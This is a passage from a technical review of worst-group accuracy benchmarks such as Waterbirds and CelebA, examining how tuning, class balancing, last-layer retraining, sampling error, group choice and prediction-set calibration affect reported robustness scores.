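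| Method | Waterbirds: labels in both sets | Waterbirds: validation only | Waterbirds: neither | CelebA: labels in both sets | CelebA: validation only | CelebA: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 48.3 |
| Balanced softmax | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 69.6 |
| Weighted loss | 86.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
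| Group DRO | 78.6 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 73.7 |

Balanced softmax adjusts the network's predicted probabilities during training to account for the number of examples in each class. The weighted loss gives examples from small groups or classes more influence on the training objective, which on average has the same effect as drawing them more often.

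The table below compares the two methods that appear in all three studies, using the most favourable of Yang and colleagues' conditions.

| Study | Waterbirds: ordinary training | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ordinary training | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | 79.7 | 86.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 89.0 |

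All three studies started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, yet their scores from ordinary training varied by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. Differences between methods within a single paper are often much smaller.

Group DRO probably scored low on Waterbirds in Yang and colleagues' study because of the range of settings they searched. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs a strong penalty on large parameter values, and they set it to 1.0 for Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues' best group DRO run on Waterbirds used the same penalty and a learning rate of 0.00001. Yang and colleagues did not list this penalty among the settings they searched, and their lowest learning rate was 0.0001. On CelebA, where Idrissi and colleagues' best run used only a weak penalty, group DRO did well in both studies. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when every method gets the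 same search, because the search may exclude settings that one method needs.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), a more recent comparison, also found large gaps between its ResNet-50 results and published worst-group accuracies. It trained only the last layer for each method, using the same extracted features. According to the paper, the comparison with published scores is not like-for-like, because its training setup was deliberately simple and it measured accuracy on a pooled evaluation set. The gaps show how much a score depends on training and evaluation conditions, but they do not show that the published scores are wrong.

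### Rare blond hair and the link with gender

A classifier can fail on CelebA's blond men for two reasons. The first is that blond hair is rare overall, at 14.9% of training images, so "not blond" is the safer prediction when an image is unclear. The second, and the only one that involves the spurious correlation, is that blond hair is much rarer among men than among women, so a network can improve its accuracy by requiring stronger evidence to label a man blond.

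Balancing the classes removes the first cause but leaves the second. The training set has 138,503 non-blond images and 24,267 blond ones, so balancing the classes multiplies the odds of blond hair by 138,503/24,267, or about 5.7, for women and men alike. The resulting shares of blond people are:

| Training data | Blond among women | Blond among men |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Classes balanced | 64.6% | 10.6% |
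| Groups balanced | 50% | 50% |

Balancing the classes leaves gender as informative about hair colour as before, because the odds of blond hair remain about 15 times as high for women as for men. Gender stops predicting hair colour only when the groups are balanced.

Yang and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. Balanced softmax uses only the class sizes, while the weighted loss used the group sizes when group labels were available in training. With settings chosen on the test set in every case, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 62.6% for ordinary training, 83.3% for balanced softmax and 89.7% for the weighted loss. Correcting for class size produced about three quarters of the gain (20.7 of 27.1 points). On Waterbirds the three scores were 69.1%, 74.1% and 86.9%, and the same correction produced a little over a quarter of the gain (5.0 of 17.8 points).

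This contrast fits the strength of the two correlations. Yang and colleagues measured how much the spurious feature $A$ and the label $Y$ reveal about each other with normalized mutual information,

$$
\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},
$$

where $I$ is the information the two share and $H$ is the uncertainty in each. The measure runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA.

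Idrissi and colleagues' results show less clearly how much of the gain comes from correcting class imbalance. On CelebA, ordinary training already reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Upweighting the classes raised this by 3.2 points and upweighting the groups by 4.6. Subsampling the classes raised it by almost nothing and subsampling the groups by 5.9 points. The share due to class imbalance therefore depends on the balancing technique and on how well the researchers tuned ordinary training.

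*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of class-balancing technique alone can change the result considerably. On CelebA, subsampling the classes gave ordinary training its best worst-group accuracy, while weighting the loss by class gave a very poor one. Idrissi and colleagues had found subsampling classes the weaker technique. The two teams may disagree partly because of when they stopped training. Both saw worst-group accuracy fall during long runs with upweighting, but Idrissi and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation set.

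A high score on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a method deals with spurious correlations in particular. A method that uses no information about gender can achieve most of the improvement by correcting for the rarity of blond hair. To show that a new method does more than this, researchers would have to compare it with well-tuned, class-balanced ordinary training.

### What ordinary training has already learned

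Kirichenko and colleagues concluded from their tests on grey backgrounds that networks trained in the ordinary way learn to recognize the birds but give the background too much weight. Their comparison of two networks supports this. The one trained on balanced backgrounds scored 91.9% on the normal test images, 18 points more than the one trained on the usual correlated images, but its lead on the grey images was only 1 point. Refitting the last layer also removed about three quarters of the ordinary networks' errors on the worst group of each dataset, without changing how the networks extract features.

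Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether group DRO and similar methods learn better features than ordinary training does. They trained networks with each method, then replaced the final layer with one fitted on group-balanced validation images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training after the replacement and fell from 90.6% to 90.0% for group DRO.

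The same pattern appeared on five other datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. After the last layer was refitted, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points. These two image datasets matter because they look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so a network has to learn the relevant features from the new data. However, the X-ray training images had no group labels, so the comparison on that dataset covered only ordinary training and class weighting.

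Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by balancing the data separately for the final layer and for the rest of the network. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the data for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while balancing it for the rest of the network lowered accuracy by 0.3. On datasets with class imbalance, the first change raised it by 11.9 points and the second lowered it by 0.2. On datasets where some values of the attribute were simply rare, balancing the data for the final layer made no difference, and balancing it for the rest of the network added 1.1 points. Features learned without balancing were therefore good enough for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but not for rare attribute values.

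These experiments show that Waterbirds and CelebA scores mainly measure how a classifier weights features it has already learned. The scores are little evidence of whether one training method learns the core feature better than another. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiment, group DRO's 22-point lead on Waterbirds disappeared once both networks had a comparable final layer. Researchers who want to compare learned features have to refit the last layer first, as that experiment did.

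The standard score is still meaningful. Users of a classifier see only its predictions, and a network that has learned to recognize a gull can still misclassify one because of the trees behind it. Worst-group accuracy detects that failure whatever its cause. But a higher score does not show that a method has taught the network to recognize anything new.

#### Where the explanation stops

Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit to refitting the last layer. They built images with a handwritten digit in the top half as the spurious feature and a harder picture in the bottom half as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer could recover the core feature almost fully. It could not do so when the digit matched the label in every training image and the picture was a car or a truck. Waterbirds and CelebA do not test this case,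 because both contain some examples that break the correlation.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to realistic medical data. They concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. A model's worst-group score can therefore improve while the model still relies partly on the shortcut.

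Hill and colleagues examined why refitting the last layer works. The earlier *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* had reported gains even when the held-out images were as imbalanced as the training set, and called this a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge towards a single point. They found little sign of it in training runs of normal length.

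They then varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, in both the original training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting the last layer tended to help only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and tended to do harm when they were worse balanced. The earlier gain on Waterbirds came from refitting the layer on part of the validation set, in which the backgrounds are already balanced. The benefit comes from the balanced data, and refitting only the last layer is a way to use them with little compute.

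### The starting network

If a method mostly reweights existing features, its score should depend heavily on their quality. Yang and colleagues tested this by running the same methods with different networks and pretraining data. ViT-B is an image network with a different architecture from ResNet-50, and SWAG is a collection of 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. CLIP networks learn from images paired with text. The figures are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, with group labels available in both sets.

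| Starting network | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.5 | 74.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 51.2 | 52.6 | 80.4 |
| ViT-B, SWAG | 82.7 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| ViT-B, OpenAI's CLIP | 40.4 | 40.4 | 78.2 |

Ordinary training's scores varied by 42 points across these four networks. It scored higher starting from SWAG than group DRO did starting from the usual ResNet-50 in the same study. Last-layer retraining's scores varied by 12 points, and it scored highest with every network.

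Izmailov and colleagues obtained even higher scores by changing only the starting network. With ConvNeXt, a newer architecture, ordinary training followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. The same procedure with a ResNet-50 reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, so the newer network added about 6 points. Researchers who combine a new mitigation method with a newer network could easily credit the method with this gain.

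Part of the 97% comes from agreeing with wrong labels in Waterbirds. To score 97% on the 642 images labelled as waterbirds on land, the network can disagree with at most 19 labels. An estimated 45 of those images actually show landbirds, so the network must have classified at least 26 of them as waterbirds.

### Group labels in the validation set

Many methods are designed for training data without group labels, but their settings are still chosen using validation data with group labels. In the MaskTune paper's CelebA table, Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% with group labels in the validation set and 40.6% without them. The lower figure is below the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues report for ordinary training.

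Idrissi and colleagues measured the same effect for all seven of their methods by choosing each method's settings and stopping point by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The scores below are averages over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
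| Upweighting groups | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Ordinary training lost almost 16 points, so the group labels used to select it accounted for much of its strong performance in this study. The order of the methods also changed, with Just Train Twice falling below ordinary training and group DRO falling below subsampling.

Yang and colleagues found that a better selection rule avoids much of this loss. They compared various rules with an ideal one that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Choosing by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below the ideal on CelebA and 7.2 points below it on Waterbirds. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which needs no group labels, reduced these gaps to 5.0 and 0.8 points.

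They therefore suggest that group labels may be unnecessary for validation, and report that going without them lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average across all 12 datasets. But the loss on CelebA was much larger. Group DRO fell from 78.5% to 68.3%, last-layer retraining from 86.3% to 73.7%, and Just Train Twice from 66.0% to 48.3%. On Waterbirds, none of the three changed by more than 0.2 points.

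The composition of the validation sets explains this difference. Men make up only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so raising accuracy on blond men from 50% to 90% would raise accuracy on the whole blond class by just 2.4 points, which has little effect on a rule based on classes. In Waterbirds, half the validation images in each class have the mismatched background, so accuracy on a class already reflects accuracy on the rare groups. Balancing the classes therefore also balances the groups, even without group labels, which is probably why last-layer retraining still reached 89.0% when Yang and colleagues withheld them.

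Defenders of the usual procedure reply that labelling a validation set is realistic and takes modest effort. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field use group labels to tune their settings. They argue that anyone who has these labels should use them to fit a better model rather than only to choose settings. New work still relies on group labels. Jo and colleagues, for example, used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose both their settings and when to stop training.

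The reply is convincing for CelebA. Its validation set has the same natural imbalance as its training set, and last-layer retraining needs only 182 images from each of the four groups. Annotators would have to record the gender of 3,056 blond people to find all 182 blond men in the validation set, which is equivalent to labeling about 2% of the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues nearly doubled worst-group accuracy with this retraining.

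It is less convincing for Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced as well as labelled. If the set's 1,199 images had the same proportions as the training set, about 14 would show waterbirds on land, instead of 133. Each of those 14 images would change the group's accuracy by 7 points, which is too coarse for choosing between similar settings. At that rate, collecting 133 such images would take a sample of about 11,400, more than twice the size of the training set. Researchers would also have to know in advance that the background was the feature to label.

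## How chance and the choice of groups affect worst-group accuracy

After the reruns, many methods score within a few points of one another, and the choice of test images alone can produce gaps of that size. The smallest test groups are the 180 blond men in CelebA and the two groups of 642 waterbirds each in Waterbirds.

### Sampling error in small groups

The 180 photographs stand in for all the blond men a classifier might meet, and another 180 would give a slightly different score. If the true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test has $n$ images of it, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

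$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},
$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At an accuracy of 88%, that is 4.7 points either way for the blond men and 2.5 points for a group of 642 waterbirds. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses the Wilson interval, which takes account of the fact that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For the blond men, it runs from 82.4% to 92.0%.

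The gaps between published methods are often smaller than this. Jo and colleagues list scores for nine mitigation methods, including their own. On CelebA, seven of the nine score between 88.8% and 91.0%, a range of 2.2 points, or four photographs of blond men. On Waterbirds, seven score between 88.5% and 90.8%, a range of about 15 images. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reprints scores in which last-layer retraining is 1.5 points ahead of group DRO on Waterbirds and 0.6 points, or one photograph, behind it on CelebA.

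Two methods tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest, because an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. Only the images on which the two classifiers disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on 10% of a group, the 95% interval for that difference is about 4.6 points either way for the blond men and 2.4 points for a waterbird group. If one classifier got four more blond men right than the other, it would be right on 11 of the 18 photographs on which they disagree, and the other would be right on 7. Tossing a fair coin 18 times gives a split at least that uneven about half the time.

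Sampling error cannot explain group DRO's original 41-point lead over ordinary training on CelebA, and it probably does not explain the 7.2-point lead that remained when Idrissi and colleagues reran the comparison. It could explain the 1.6-point lead they found on Waterbirds.

The "±" figures in published tables usually show how much the score varied between training runs, so they leave out the sampling error that comes from using a limited number of test images. Last-layer retraining's score on Waterbirds, for example, has a reported spread of 0.2 points, while the sampling error for 642 images at that accuracy is 2.0 points either way. Every run uses the same test images, so more runs cannot reduce this error. *GRIT* (2025), which proposes a method that learns from pairs of images, states that its intervals describe variation in training with the test examples held fixed.

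### Why the minimum is too low on average

Taking the minimum adds an error in one direction. Suppose a classifier is truly 90% accurate on both groups of waterbirds. Each measured accuracy will be a little above or below 90%, and the score is whichever is lower. It will therefore usually be below 90%, although each accuracy is right on average. In general, for measured accuracies $\hat a_g$ with true values $a_g$,

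$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat a_g\Big] \;\le\; \min_g a_g .
$$

If two groups have the same true accuracy and the noise is independent and roughly normal, the lower of their measured accuracies is on average 0.56 standard errors below the true value. For the two waterbird groups, this is about 0.7 points. With four such groups, the lowest is on average 1.03 standard errors below.

The size of this bias depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. Liu and colleagues' ordinary network for CelebA correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and at least 89% of every other group, so chance could hardly change which group had the lowest accuracy, and the bias was close to zero. The bias can be larger when a method brings the groups' accuracies closer together, so worst-group accuracy slightly understates the progress of the methods that equalize the groups best. A bias of 0.7 points is negligible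 beside a gain of 40 points, but it is as large as some of the gaps between leading methods.

Measures of the gap between groups have the opposite bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures, such as the difference between the best and the worst group, exaggerate inequality on average. For the variance between $K$ groups, they derived the exact excess:

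$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] \;=\; \text{true variance} \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,
$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s accuracy. With 50 people per group and a true accuracy of 90% in all of them, the groups would appear to differ with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

The usual way to handle uncertainty is the bootstrap, which randomly resamples the test set many times and recomputes the score each time. Lum and colleagues found that this makes the problem worse, because resampling adds more sampling noise. They proposed an estimator that subtracts the noise from both the original sample and the resampling. On a standard dataset of incomes, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected estimate did not.

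### The best of many noisy scores

A researcher who compares many candidates and reports the best also selects for luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the combined effect of choosing the best candidate and scoring it on its worst group. Their candidates were language-model prompts rather than trained networks. Automatic optimizers wrote most of them, trying to improve on a starting prompt. Marchenko and Somov added eleven one-line edits that mainly changed how readily the model answers "yes".

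They used three tests. In CivilComments, the groups were eight identities that a comment may mention. In MultiNLI, they were ten genres of text rather than the usual groups based on negation. The third test was to classify comments in six languages as toxic or not. They computed each group's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, and used the lowest as the score.

The chance baseline is the gain that the best of $N$ prompts would show, on average, if none were really better than the starting prompt. Marchenko and Somov computed it as follows:

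1. Draw a new test set from the existing examples, with replacement, and use the same draw for every prompt.
2. Compute each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on that draw.
3. Subtract the gain the prompt had on the real test set, so that only noise remains.
4. Record the largest of the $N$ results.
5. Repeat 4,000 times and take the average.

They call the 95th percentile of the recorded values the noise ceiling. The gains, in percentage points, were:

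| Test | Prompts | Best gain | Chance baseline | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by less than the gain expected from chance. Only the gain on MultiNLI exceeded the noise ceiling. Much of this noise comes from taking the lowest accuracy across groups, which made the gain expected from chance about three times as large as for balanced accuracy on the whole test set.

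Of the CivilComments prompts, 14 significantly raised accuracy on the worse of the two labels and 17 significantly lowered it. But none significantly raised balanced accuracy on the whole test, so the prompts mostly reduced errors on one label while increasing errors on the other.

The usual CivilComments score can rise when a classifier gains accuracy on one label and loses it on the other, because each group contains only one label. In Marchenko and Somov's version of the score, one prompt raised accuracy on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people by 22 points but lowered accuracy on toxic ones from 82.4% to 60.8%, so balanced accuracy for that identity hardly changed. CelebA's groups also contain one label each. A classifier that labels more people blond will do better on blond men and worse on dark-haired women, and the score will rise as long as blond men remain the worst group.

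### When the worst group changes

Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain when another group becomes the worst. In the multilingual test, the model did worst on Amharic, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. One optimized prompt raised this to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, a change that could be due to chance, and became the worst language. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Another prompt raised accuracy on Amharic by less (5.5 points) but worst-group accuracy by more (3.4 points), so the two measures rank the prompts differently.

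A small gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds can hide a large change in one group. Liu and colleagues' ordinary network was right on 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of landbirds on water. A method that helped only with waterbirds on land could raise accuracy on them by 20 points, but worst-group accuracy would rise by only 0.7 points because landbirds on water would become the worst group. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men could rise by almost 42 points before another group became the worst. Researchers would see the large change on Waterbirds only if they reported accuracy for all four groups.

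Chance changes which group is worst more often on some tests than on others. When Marchenko and Somov redrew the CivilComments test, a typical prompt kept the same worst identity in 47% of the draws, and measured worst-group accuracy was on average 1.3 points too low. On the other two tests, the worst group stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and the bias was about a tenth of a point or less. They also compared pairs of prompts on random halves of the CivilComments test. When two prompts differed clearly in worst-group accuracy on one half, the same prompt scored higher on the other half 60% of the time. For the average over groups, the figure was 89%.

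### The number and choice of groups

Dividing a test set into more groups leaves fewer examples in each. To isolate this effect, Marchenko and Somov randomly divided the MultiNLI test examples into groups of equal size, reusing the model's existing answers. Of the 22 optimized prompts, 17 had a significant gain when the whole test set was treated as one group, but none did with ten groups. The average size of the differences did not change, but the confidence intervals widened roughly with the square root of the number of groups.

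A benchmark with many groups can therefore fail to detect a real improvement. CelebA has only four groups, but they differ greatly in size. The 180 images of blond men that usually determine its worst-group accuracy make up 0.9% of the test set.

The designer's choice of groups matters at least as much as their number. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) notes that for any classifier that makes mistakes, some assignment of group labels gives a worst-group accuracy of zero, such as one that puts the misclassified images in their own group. A low score is therefore informative only if the designer chose the groups for a reason independent of the classifier's errors, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

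*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes a method that avoids fixed groups. It estimates the worst performance among all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. A user can also ask how small a subpopulation can be before performance becomes unacceptable. The estimate is less precise when $\alpha$ is small, because the bound on its error is proportional to $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ set to the blond men's share of the CelebA test set, the bound is about eleven times as large as with $\alpha$ set to 10%.

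### Checks that carry over to image classifiers

Marchenko and Somov list seven checks on whether a gain in worst-group accuracy is real, and all but one of them work with existing predictions. They designed the checks for prompts, but most also work for trained networks if ordinary training replaces the starting prompt.

| Check | Question | Use for Waterbirds and CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics without groups | Does accuracy improve before any grouping? | Carries over directly |
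| Random groups | Do random groups give the same result as the real ones? | Carries over if the random groups keep the real labels and sizes |
| Selection baseline | Is the best gain larger than chance would give the best of $N$? | Carries over with an allowance for retraining |
| Group stability | Does the same group stay worst on redrawn test sets? | Carries over directly |
| Number of groups | Does the finding hold with more or fewer groups? | Carries over only in part |
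| Initially worst group | How much did the group that started last gain? | Carries over directly |
| Model transfer | Does the gain hold on another model? | Requires new training runs |

The selection baseline needs the most care. A language model that always picks its most likely answer responds to a prompt in nearly the same way each time, but retraining a network changes its predictions. Resampling the test images doesn't capture that variation, so the baseline also requires several training runs, along with a full count of the candidates, including unpublished variants.

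Suppose ten new methods are all exactly as good as group DRO on CelebA, and each disagrees with it on 10% of the blond men. By a rough calculation, if the ten networks' departures from a common pattern of errors are independent, the best will beat group DRO by about 2.6 points on average when each method is run once. That is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the seven leading scores in Jo and colleagues' list. Averaging over several runs would lower the figure, because part of the disagreement comes from randomness in training.

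Changing the number of groups is less useful here. Merging waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water would average accuracy over cases where the background misleads the model and cases where it helps. Splitting the groups further, for instance by age in CelebA, would leave even fewer images in each.

The transfer check was the hardest to pass in the original study. With Gemma 3 12B, four prompts significantly improved the group that initially ranked last. None of these gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts became significantly harmful. For images, the equivalent check is to repeat a comparison with other starting networks. Last-layer retraining does well on this check, with the highest score on Waterbirds for all four networks that Yang and colleagues tried.

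Marchenko and Somov's evidence comes from three text tests, each with equal numbers of examples per label, so their numbers may not apply to images. Before collecting the data for their follow-up studies, they wrote down 18 predictions, of which five held, four held in part and nine failed. That is a reason to run the checks on each benchmark rather than guess the outcome.

### Shifts within a group

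High worst-group accuracy implies good performance on any mixture of the groups only if the kinds of images within each group stay the same. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when they change.

For Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues restricted the training images of waterbirds on land to waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, and the test images to seabirds, such as gulls and puffins. For CelebA, none of the blond men in the training images wore glasses, and all of those in the test images did. They trained models with five methods that use group labels. LISA blends pairs of training images. Progressive data expansion (PDE), introduced in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), starts on a small set with equal numbers from each group and adds the remaining data in stages. For last-layer retraining, they used only the training images, without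 the usual held-out set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds: original | Waterbirds: shifted | CelebA: original | CelebA: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

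PDE's score on CelebA fell the most, from 91.0% to 56.3%. Jo and colleagues report the fall as "about 34.7%", but it is 34.7 percentage points, or 38% of the original score. PDE ranked first on the standard test and second to last on the shifted one. The effect was much smaller on Waterbirds, where the two apparent gains come from labelling errors in the original dataset.

Sampling error is a concern here too, because few blond men in CelebA wear glasses. The shifted test group is therefore small, and anything unusual about its images affects all five methods. PDE's score also varied by 11.2 points across three runs. But even with only 50 images in the group, the margin of error would be about 14 points, and the scores of four of the five methods fell by more than 28 points.

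It is less certain why accuracy fell. Blond men with glasses may be harder to classify, perhaps because more of them are older and their hair is closer to grey. Training on blond men with glasses as well, and testing on the same photographs, would control for this. Jo and colleagues offer some evidence that the glasses mattered. In a sample of images that group DRO misclassified, maps of the regions that influenced its prediction highlighted the face or the glasses and not the hair. If that is typical, a network can score 89% on the standard test and still depend on details that are common among the blond men it was trained on.

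### Worst-group accuracy and prediction sets

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, by Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, uses prediction sets to test whether a model with good worst-group accuracy is also more trustworthy for that group. A prediction set replaces a model's single answer with a list of plausible labels. On Waterbirds, it can contain "waterbird", "landbird", both or neither. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the correct label.

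Conformal prediction is a common way to build the sets. It takes labelled images that the model has not trained on, scores each by how poorly the correct label fits the model's output, and finds the threshold that 90% of these scores fall below. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is under the threshold. This guarantees about 90% coverage over all images of the same kind, but not within each group.

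In one experiment, Octadion and colleagues used features from a CLIP network and fitted the final layer to Waterbirds by ordinary training. The prediction sets covered 89% of all test images but only 51% of the worst group, waterbirds on land. An identity they derive shows how both can be true. If the worst group makes up a share $\pi$ of the images used to set the threshold, and $c_w$ and $c_o$ are the coverage of that group and of all other images, then

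$$
0.90 - c_w = (1-\pi)\,(c_o - c_w).
$$

The worst group made up only $\pi = 2.5\%$ of the images, so 91% coverage of the other images is enough to bring total coverage to 90%, even with 51% coverage in the worst group.

They then gave each group its own threshold without changing the model, and worst-group coverage rose from 51% to 85%. Across four sets of features and both datasets, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 35.8 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones. Retraining the whole network gave the same pattern. Group DRO raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.6% to 73.8%. With separate thresholds, however, worst-group coverage was 86.1% for group DRO and 86.5% for ordinary training.

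Even with separate thresholds, coverage in the worst group was 86.6% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, although average coverage over the four groups was 90.2%. Most of the shortfall from 90% arises because the lowest of four noisy estimates tends to fall below the true value. When Octadion and colleagues simulated a procedure that was exactly right for every group, the worst group still came out at 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA.

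The threshold rule generally matters far more than training, but training can also improve coverage when all groups share a threshold. With a shared threshold, last-layer retraining brought the CLIP model's worst-group coverage to 85%, the same level that separate thresholds achieved for the ordinary model. In seven of the eight combinations of features and dataset, the method with the highest worst-group accuracy had a coverage shortfall that was not significantly larger than the smallest. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a fair guide to coverage when groups share a threshold. It is nearly irrelevant to coverage under separate thresholds, which aim at 90% for every group by design and so leave training little to change.

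Coverage must also be weighed against set size, because a set containing both labels is always correct but uninformative. For the CLIP model, separate thresholds increased the average size of the worst group's sets from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Better training might make these sets smaller. The best mitigation method gave the worst group smaller sets than ordinary training in five of six comparisons, though the evidence was too weak to rank the methods. Using separate thresholds also requires knowing each new image's group, or at least its background. Predicting this information from the network's features worked almost as well as knowing it in most cases.

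The evidence from CelebA is weaker. Octadion and colleagues resampled the photographs so that 95% of the blond people were men, which reverses the natural correlation. Blond men then made up nearly half of the images used to set the thresholds, but these were about 7,100 draws from roughly 140 different photographs. The repeated draws add no information about blond men beyond those photographs.

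## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

Bell and colleagues compared benchmarks using worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues, and found that the best methods often differ from one benchmark to another. For example, last-layer retraining had the highest score on Waterbirds (91.0%) but the second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%). Bell and colleagues found a similar pattern across the datasets in WILDS.

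NICO++ contains photographs of 60 classes of objects, animals and plants in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Each combination of class and context is a group. Scores average 37.8% on NICO++ and 78.4% on Waterbirds, but their spread is similar, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 6.2 points. Bell and colleagues therefore rule out saturation, in which all methods score so well that their ranking means little.

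### How strong the disagreement is

Bell and colleagues measure agreement with Pearson's r, the correlation between the methods' scores on two benchmarks. It runs from −1 to 1, and a single unusual score can change it a great deal. Yang and colleagues' tables list 19 methods, which give these correlations:

| Benchmarks | All 19 methods | Without one unusual method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | 0.70 (without MMD) |
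| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | 0.18 (without last-layer retraining) |

MMD, which pushes a network's features towards the same distribution in every domain, came fifth on Waterbirds but scored 24.4% on CelebA, almost 29 points below the next-lowest method. Without MMD, Waterbirds and CelebA agree fairly well. The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ also depends on a single method, last-layer retraining. Even with all 19 methods included, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.33, so these scores do not show that methods that do well on Waterbirds generally do badly on NICO++.

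Last-layer retraining probably did badly on NICO++ because it had to fit a final layer for 60 classes to a validation set with about 145 images per class, a problem unrelated to spurious correlations. Its average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training. A test with two classes, such as Waterbirds, is unlikely to reveal this weakness.

The NICO++ scores are also noisy, because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of up to 360 group accuracies, each measured on about 50 test images or fewer. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well, tied for 15th of 19 methods on NICO++ in Yang and colleagues' results but ranked first when Bell and colleagues reran the methods.

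Noise makes two tests seem to agree less than they do. *Measured or Real?* (2026) discusses this problem for scores computed from trained models, such as how hard a training example is. It defines a score's reliability as the share of the differences that would reappear after retraining with a new random seed. If two tests have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, Spearman's classic formula gives

$$
r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}.
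$$

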